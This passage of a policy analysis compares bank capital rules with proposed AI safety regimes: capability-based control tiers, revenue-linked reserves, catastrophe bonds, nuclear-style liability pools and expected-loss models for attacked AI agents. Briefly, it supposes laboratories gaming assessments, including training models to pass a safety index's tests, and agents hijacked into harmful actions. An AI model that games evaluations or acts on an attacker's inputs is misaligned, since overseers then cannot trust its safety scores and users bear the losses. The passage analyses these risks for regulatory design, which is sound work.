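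It would be safer for an AI scheme to start with substantial controls and loosen them slowly based on the index. Banks get up to 12 months' notice before their countercyclical buffer rises, which is too long for a sector that moves this fast. An index that lagged by even three months would trigger tighter controls only after the models were already in use.

### Systemically important laboratories

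The strictest rules would apply to "systemically important AI institutions", meaning the leading laboratories and the major suppliers of computing power. Small projects would face little paperwork. The closest existing equivalent is the EU's category of models with systemic risk. A separate proposal reported by interest.co.nz uses a similar label for a different danger, the financial system's dependence on certain AI companies, cloud platforms and chip makers. It would designate those companies and require them to prove their operational resilience in place of capital.

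Designation also gives the coordinator a view across laboratories that no single laboratory has. Mehta wants it to look for links between them, such as shared training data, cloud providers, test suites and software tools. For example, the same kind of jailbreak working at two laboratories within one reporting period would trigger an alarm. Current practice leaves a gap here because each company's framework covers only its own models. Mehta admits that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before anyone could measure such links, and that the equivalent figures for AI don't exist yet.

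### Gaming, and how Basel responded

A laboratory that assigned its own values for A and R would have an incentive to choose low ones. Banks had the same incentive when their internal models began to determine their capital requirements, and there is good evidence that they acted on it. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany, where some banks had switched to the model-based approach. The risk estimates that banks gave their regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the default rates that followed. Loans made under the new approach had lower risk weights, yet they defaulted more often and carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew they were risky. The final version, *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (2022), adds that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

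The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledged the problem and introduced the output floor of 72.5 percent. It also barred banks from using their own models for shares they own and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, fines and failed systems. The Committee noted that some risks, including loans that almost never default, cannot be modelled reliably. US agencies now want to go further. Orrick (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal to scrap the approaches that rely on internal models for the largest banks. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the US version would still allow models for market risk, but without the 72.5 percent floor.

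Mehta draws three remedies from this history. With standard tables, any trained evaluator could assign A and R from the facts. Laboratories would publish their own ECAR next to the standard one, so anyone could see the gap. Outside auditors would have the right to check the inputs, and serious misreporting would carry penalties. Publishing both figures is the easiest of these, and laboratories could start doing it voluntarily right away.

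The tables are a weaker protection than a bank's output floor, which Mehta compares them to. The floor rests on a separate calculation, but the tables would feed the same formula as the laboratory's own method, so both figures would be wrong if multiplying compute by reach is the wrong way to measure danger. The percentage also needs care, because a discount that is harmless when capital rises smoothly can remove every control when the controls depend on a threshold. If the standard tables gave Model X 6.4×10²⁵ and the laboratory's own method gave 3.15×10²⁵, a Basel-style floor of 72.5 percent would set the score at 4.6×10²⁵, just under the top tier.

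Banks have also gamed the date of measurement. EU regulators have scored the biggest banks largely on their year-end accounts, and the banks have cut back their activity at that time, mainly their dealings with other financial firms. Several lowered their capital requirements this way, and a few seem to have avoided designation altogether. Relative scoring makes this worse. SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* explains that a bank's score rises when its peers lower theirs, so each has more reason to join in. The Federal Reserve now proposes to average several indicators over the year and to use narrower bands so that a small change in score matters less.

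Both fixes would suit ECAR. A laboratory could cut Model X off from the code system for the week of the assessment and restore it afterwards, and an average of daily reach would reveal the change. Narrower tiers would reduce the reward for getting from 5.1×10²⁵ to 4.9×10²⁵. Under Mehta's relative scale, though, peers affect one another in the opposite direction. When one laboratory builds a more autonomous model, its rivals' scores fall, so a race makes every laboratory except the leader look safer.

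The slow pace of the bank reforms is the least encouraging part of the precedent. Regulators agreed the floor in 2017, a decade after the crisis began, and planned to raise it in steps from 50 percent in 2022 to 72.5 percent in 2027. According to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025), Britain intends to introduce the package in January 2027 and its rules on market-risk models a year later. Meanwhile, Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* argues that the American proposals of March 2026 would substantially weaken the capital rules for the largest banks.

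### What a laboratory doesn't have

Mehta lists four places where the comparison with banking fails, and the first is the most damaging. A bank has a balance sheet, on which assets must equal debts plus capital. An auditor can check a loan against the borrower's records, and one bank's claim on another should appear as a debt in the other's books. Capability has no equivalent accounting rule. An auditor might confirm the compute figure from hardware and electricity records, but autonomy and reach are judgements, with no independent records to check them against.

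Second, markets price a bank's risk every day through its shares and borrowing costs, but no such price exists for the danger of a model in a laboratory. Third, credit booms last for years, while AI capabilities can shift within weeks or a few months, which leaves supervisors little time for judgement. Finally, a central bank can act as lender of last resort if banks' buffers are not enough in a panic. Nobody can do anything comparable once a misaligned system has spread, so the controls applied beforehand have to be sufficient on their own. This is a reason to set larger buffers than banks hold, but it doesn't show how much larger they should be.

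Mehta also warns that the government could abuse the scheme, a danger most such proposals leave out. A coordinator that receives confidential reports from every leading laboratory could use them to monitor the laboratories, demand back doors or punish companies that have fallen out of favour. Mehta would limit by law how the data can be used, keep model weights and user data out of the reports, let courts review the coordinator's decisions and end the scheme unless legislators renew it. This matters because a later government would inherit the reporting channels set up during the initial voluntary pilot.

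Mehta raises the hardest objection to the proposal. The three metrics are estimates built on other estimates, and the agency that would host the scheme currently shows little interest in enforcement. The ratios and tiers might therefore make the system look rigorous even though it lacks the conditions that make them work in banking, and a laboratory that passed all three tests could cite them as proof of safety. Mehta replies that the scheme borrows the function of the Basel rules, not their form, and that the metrics are meant to be calibrated or refuted in a pilot. Banks' risk weights are imperfect too, and making laboratories write the estimates down, attaching controls to them and letting outsiders review them would already be useful.

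That is a fair reason to collect the numbers but a poor reason to act on them, because the pilot Mehta describes couldn't provide the calibration. In its exercises, teams would simulate a theft, a compromised supplier or a sudden jump in capability across several laboratories. Observers would time how quickly people sort the reports, apply fixes and remove the intruder, and would judge how well the laboratories disclosed what happened. These exercises would test the reporting layer well, but they wouldn't show whether a model at 6.4×10²⁵ is any more dangerous than one at 3.15×10²⁵, which is what the boundary at 5×10²⁵ depends on.

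## Reserves, insurance and bonds as capital against AI harm

Mehta's controls restrict what a model can do but provide no money for its victims. In 2026 Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed that AI developers hold a capital reserve equal to a percentage of their token revenue. Token revenue is the money customers pay for the text a developer's models read and write. The percentage would rise as models became more capable and harder to verify.

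| Kind of model | What outsiders can verify | Reserve as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with bounded outputs | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General and audited | The model passes standard tests and outside attacks, with some proofs | 5–10% |
| Highly capable, able to act on its own | Little, because nobody can verify its reasoning | 20–35% or more |

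Chatwell offers these rates as an illustration and does not derive them from an estimate of losses. He argues that safety researchers at the laboratories have a financial reason not to slow the company down, because they receive part of their pay in company shares. A reserve would give the company a reason to listen to them, because a model that nobody could verify would tie up far more money.

One reader objected that banks hold capital because they can cause direct financial losses, whereas people who worry about AI mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that those dangers matter more, but replied that money is what policymakers can control, and probably their only means of influence. He overstates how limited their options are, since the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and the European Commission can restrict a model. His case against relying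 on fines is better. A company that expects a fine someday has little reason to save for it, because idle money lowers its shareholders' return.

### The top rate applied to Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Doubling that gives an estimate of about $32.6 billion a year, which is probably too low because the company is growing. If all of it counts as token revenue, the top band requires a reserve of $6.5 billion at 20 percent and $11.4 billion at 35 percent.

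The table compares the larger figure with losses of different sizes. The insurer Parametrix estimated that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost the largest US companies about $5.4 billion. The $240 billion is a modelled loss from a terrorist attack on nuclear power plants. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) takes that figure from a US government insurance programme.

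| Loss | Size | Share that $11.4 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | All |
| A software outage like CrowdStrike's | $5.4 billion | All |
| A very destructive computer worm | $10 billion | All |
| A year of extra cybercrime if everyone could use a model like Claude Mythos Preview | $68 billion | 17% |
| An attack on nuclear plants that releases radiation | $240 billion | 5% |
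| A catastrophe as Anthropic defined it in 2023, with damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars" | $200–900 billion | 6% to 1% |

The reserve is large enough to cover an ordinary corporate disaster but would make almost no difference in the events that Anthropic's safety policy was written to prevent. Covering even $200 billion would require a rate above 600 percent of annual revenue.

The requirement would also barely constrain Anthropic. The company has about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it could fund the whole reserve with 9 percent of its cash. A reserve that only victims could claim would still help them if Anthropic went bankrupt. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and without a separate reserve its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever cash remained.

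The reserve works better as an incentive for safety than as cover for losses. At the earlier figure of 7 cents a year per dollar of capital, an $11.4 billion reserve costs about $800 million a year. If Anthropic could verify its models well enough to move to a rate of 10 percent, the reserve would shrink by $8.1 billion, saving the company about $570 million a year, which could fund a great deal of safety research.

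But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Chatwell's rule would require no reserve for a model that only a laboratory's own researchers use, or for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because neither earns token revenue. Yet developers have the fewest other safeguards for open-weight models. A popular, harmless chatbot could require more capital than a dangerous hacking model that a few vetted customers use. A price cut would reduce the reserve without making anyone safer.

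### Bringing in someone else's money

A developer that sets its own reserve also judges its own risk. Insurance, catastrophe bonds and the liability system for US nuclear power all bring in an outside party that loses money if it judges the risk badly.

| | Liability insurance | Catastrophe bond | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Investors, up to the sum they put in | Insurers, and then every company in the industry |
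| Who sets the price without loss data | Underwriters, from audits and invented scenarios | Investors, partly from a score for safety practices | Insurers for the first layer; the second needs no advance price |
| What happens above the cap | The developer pays until it is bankrupt, and victims bear the rest | The same | The legislature decides whether the public pays |

Insurers cover a risk most easily when losses are random and not caused deliberately, when they can assess how likely and how severe the losses are, and when the largest loss has a limit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists these among its criteria. An AI-assisted biological attack meets none of them, because the attacker acts deliberately and chooses when, there is no record of such attacks, and the damage has no obvious upper limit.

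*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that the private insurance market can cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Catastrophes of that size would strain insurers without exceeding their capacity, but larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost uninsurable. In the S-1 it filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes. It also warned that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

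Insurance has already fallen short on a much smaller loss. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Insurers are adding policy clauses that exclude harm from AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes licensed independent bodies that would verify AI systems, giving underwriters a firmer basis for pricing the risk.

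### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to victims.

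The coupon contains a buffer for model error. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year, and would want a further four to six times that amount for taking the risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

The total is five to seven times the expected loss. Existing catastrophe bonds have used risk multiples of roughly two to five, with higher ones for new or poorly modelled risks. Like the banks' factor of three, the multiple allows for an estimate that may be too low, but the people who choose it lose their own money if it is too small. However, the 2 percent is a guess with no data behind it, and applying a multiple does not make it more reliable.

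If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, these rates would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could raise that to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is less than half of the $11.4 billion reserve that Chatwell's top rate would require from Anthropic alone. Replacing that reserve with bonds would cost Anthropic $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a year instead of about $800 million, so a rich developer would usually prefer to hold its own money unless a law required otherwise.

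The developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score for its safety practices. Reti and Weil expect evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research to provide the information for the score. To sell bonds, a developer would also have to publish risk measures and accept outside audits, which would discourage the kind of secrecy that METR encountered at Anthropic.

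The bond's contract must define the disaster that triggers payment, and every definition has a drawback. Payment based on a court award is accurate but slow, and victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources without permission, allows quick payment, but the amount may not match the damage. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of this mismatch. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it weakens each company's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which the money goes into escrow after a technical failure and a court later releases it.

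Two weaknesses are harder to fix. Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes are largely unrelated to the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably bring down AI shares at the same time. More seriously, investors care only about the money they can lose. If a bond pays out in full once damage reaches $1 billion, its fair price is the same whether the worst case is $2 billion or $2 trillion. A regulator could use the price to estimate how likely investors think the trigger is to be met, but not how bad the disaster could become.

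### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when private companies would not build nuclear reactors without protection from unlimited claims. Under the Price–Anderson Act, each US reactor site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments. With some 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total and commits Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

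The second layer suits a risk without data because nobody has to price the risk beforehand. Operators pay only after an accident, and only what the accident costs. Each operator also has a reason to watch the others, because it would have to pay for their mistakes.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying the nuclear precedent to frontier AI. Developers would be liable for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove negligence; exclusive, so they would claim only against the developer; and capped. Developers would have to buy insurance, partly because a company without enough assets to pay its victims has less to fear from a lawsuit. Including near misses is sensible, because a regime that covered only actual catastrophes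 might not be used until it was too late.

Pooling losses would work less well for AI than for nuclear power. Five large developers would have to promise $3.2 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $16 billion pool. Anthropic could afford that, but five developers would spread the loss much less widely than 95 reactors do. An AI disaster could also cut every developer's revenue just when they had to pay into the pool. Even the full pool would cover only 8 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe.

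Liability would also be harder to prove for AI than for nuclear reactors. The Substack writer aashishreddy points out that a reactor failure causes harm by a traceable route, while a model's answers might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to show that the developer was careless, but still has to show that the developer's model helped to cause the harm. Developers would need to keep records of how people used their models, and for open-weight models there may be none.

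The cap is the most controversial part. It makes the first layers insurable and gives victims a quick source of money, but the public in effect covers the industry's worst losses for free. This free cover is worth most to the companies with the most dangerous models. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare, in stages, a federal backstop for correlated AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. If the government charged for the backstop, the free cover would shrink, but someone would have to set the price.

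### How underwriters could price an event nobody has seen

For the past decade, the US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks as part of its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the programme after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government pays most of the losses above a threshold and can later recover some or all of the money through surcharges on commercial premiums. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. One described a car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium in central Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia, and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. More than 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole programme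 costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this to AI. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The expected yearly loss is the frequency times the cost, or λ × ξ in the paper's notation. An agency adds the result to its running estimate of total risk, publishes it and commissions the next story.

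Suppose underwriters put the annual chance (λ) of an attack on a city's subway with an AI-designed nerve agent at 1 in 500, and the loss (ξ) at $20 billion. The scenario then adds λ × ξ, or $40 million a year, to the estimate of expected losses. An analyst who relies on history might still think of the scenario unprompted, with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, which is $28 million a year for this scenario alone if π is 30 percent.

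The writers and the underwriters must work separately, because people who have just imagined a disaster in convincing detail may find it too plausible. Underwriters can assign even a vivid story a frequency close to zero, so Carpenter and Ezell's team argue that the process would correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency. Even if the estimates are poor, a detailed story is useful because it shows where someone could have intervened, for example by monitoring laboratories that hold the ingredients.

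The weak point is estimating frequency. In its exercise, Treasury mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost, which they can estimate from the buildings and workers they insure. The exercise does not show that they can estimate how often an unprecedented attack will occur, and forecasts of the frequency of AI-related epidemics differed 200-fold. The mathematical model allows for underwriters' errors about losses but assumes that those errors average out to zero, so it can't show that the process removes a shared bias. It also leaves out events that no writer has imagined, so an agency that had worked through a hundred stories might become overconfident about how much risk remained.

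### Expected loss for a single AI agent

The banks' formula is much easier to apply to frequent, moderate losses. A bank calculates the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the loan it would lose in a default, times the amount outstanding. A $100,000 loan with a 2 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss in a default has an expected loss of $800.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to an AI agent that can take actions such as sending payments. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. Their expected harm is

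probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

If an agent has a probability h of taking a harmful action at each step and takes T steps before anyone reviews its work, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm times the share that nobody catches and repairs in time. The blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts.

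The paper's example is a customer-service agent that takes 12 steps per session, with parameters chosen to illustrate the method. The last row of the table assumes, for simplicity, that a harmful action puts $1,000 at risk.

| | Normal session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one harmful action | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the harm that nobody repairs | 15% | 75% |
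| Blast radius | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected loss | $7 | $1,702 |

An attacker worsens all three factors at once, so multiplying their averages understates the average loss. If 3 percent of sessions are under attack, multiplying the averages gives about $13 a session, but the true average loss is $58. In Nagaraj and Lee's full simulation, multiplying the averages gave $838 a session, while the true average was $1,775. The worst one session in a thousand lost at least $373,000, about 210 times the average. Attacks accounted for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions.

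A company that runs such agents can check its estimate. If real losses occur once in 10,000 sessions and the company handles a million sessions a year, it will see about 100 losses, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percent. It can then set a reserve, compare the reserve with the next year's losses and adjust it, as a trading desk does. Attackers will change their methods, so the company should give recent months more weight.

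An insurer can do the same, provided it notices when its customers depend on the same model. In the simulation, 256 independent agents needed $153 of capital each against losses in the worst 1 percent of cases. When all 256 ran on one foundation model, they needed $782 each. An insurer that assumed independence would hold about $39,000 for the group when it needed about $200,000. Since a few companies supply the models behind most agents, insurers can't remove this shared risk by signing up more customers.

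Nagaraj and Lee conclude that bank capital has no counterpart for AI agents, because a leaked record, a mistaken payment and a broken rule have no common unit, and a reserve can't undo an irreversible act. In their simulation, human review could not reduce the chance of an unblocked irreversible transfer below about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, or about 660 transfers a year at a million sessions a year. They recommend making such transfers impossible for the agent.

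The advice is good, but the conclusion is too strong for payments. The company can refund a customer even if it never recovers the money from the thief. At a median of $80,000 each, 660 transfers would cost about $53 million a year, a large bill that an insurer could quote for. The argument does hold when an agent's mistake kills a patient.

### What money cannot repay

US regulators value each life saved at roughly $13 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. At that value, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1.3 trillion, or about 40 years of Anthropic's current revenue. The figure helps regulators compare safety measures, but paying it would not bring anyone back. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After an extinction there would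 be no claimants and no insurer to pay them. Investors would have no reason to price that possibility into a bond, since they could not collect a coupon or suffer a loss afterwards.

Bankruptcy limits a company's losses to its assets, which may be far less than the harm it causes. Suppose a small laboratory has $100 million of assets, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model causes $10 billion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $10 million a year. The owners can lose at most their $100 million, so their expected loss is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $5 million a year but the owners only $50,000, so owners who thought only about money would not buy it.

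Insurance can make this worse, because a laboratory with full cover at a flat premium saves nothing by adopting the safeguard. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* lists the usual remedies, which are to leave part of each loss with the insured company, charge riskier companies more, and let the insurer inspect the companies it covers. The memo acknowledges that these remedies leave gaps when a company's assets are too small or many companies suffer losses at once, but it still supports insurance for thinly funded laboratories.

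Defenders of all these schemes reply that a price on risk changes what companies do, even if the money could never repair the damage. In the example, this is true only if the law requires enough insurance. If the laboratory had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million, and an insurer that recognised the safeguard would cut it by $5 million, so the laboratory would buy the safeguard. With only $500 million of cover, the discount would be $250,000, which is too little to make the safeguard worth buying. The cover has to reach about $2 billion before the discount pays for the safeguard.

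The mark-up on catastrophe bonds lowers that figure. If investors charged five to seven times the expected loss and cut the coupon in proportion to the fall in risk, $300 million to $400 million of cover would be enough. A small bond could therefore change a developer's conduct while covering almost none of the losses from a catastrophe, but only if investors could tell that the safeguard had halved the risk.

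The evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who faced higher premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. Many installed new roofs and made other improvements, which reduced the risk of damage and lowered their premiums. Insurers knew from past claims how much a new roof reduced losses, but they have no such record for a jailbreak filter or a safer training method. Some owners also accepted higher deductibles, which lowered their premiums without making the buildings safer.

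The German banks that underreported their risks are a worrying precedent, because a developer whose coupon depended on a safety score would also have a reason to improve the score by any available means, including training its models to do well on the index's tests. Bond investors would at least have a reason to look for this, because they would lose their money if the score was wrong.
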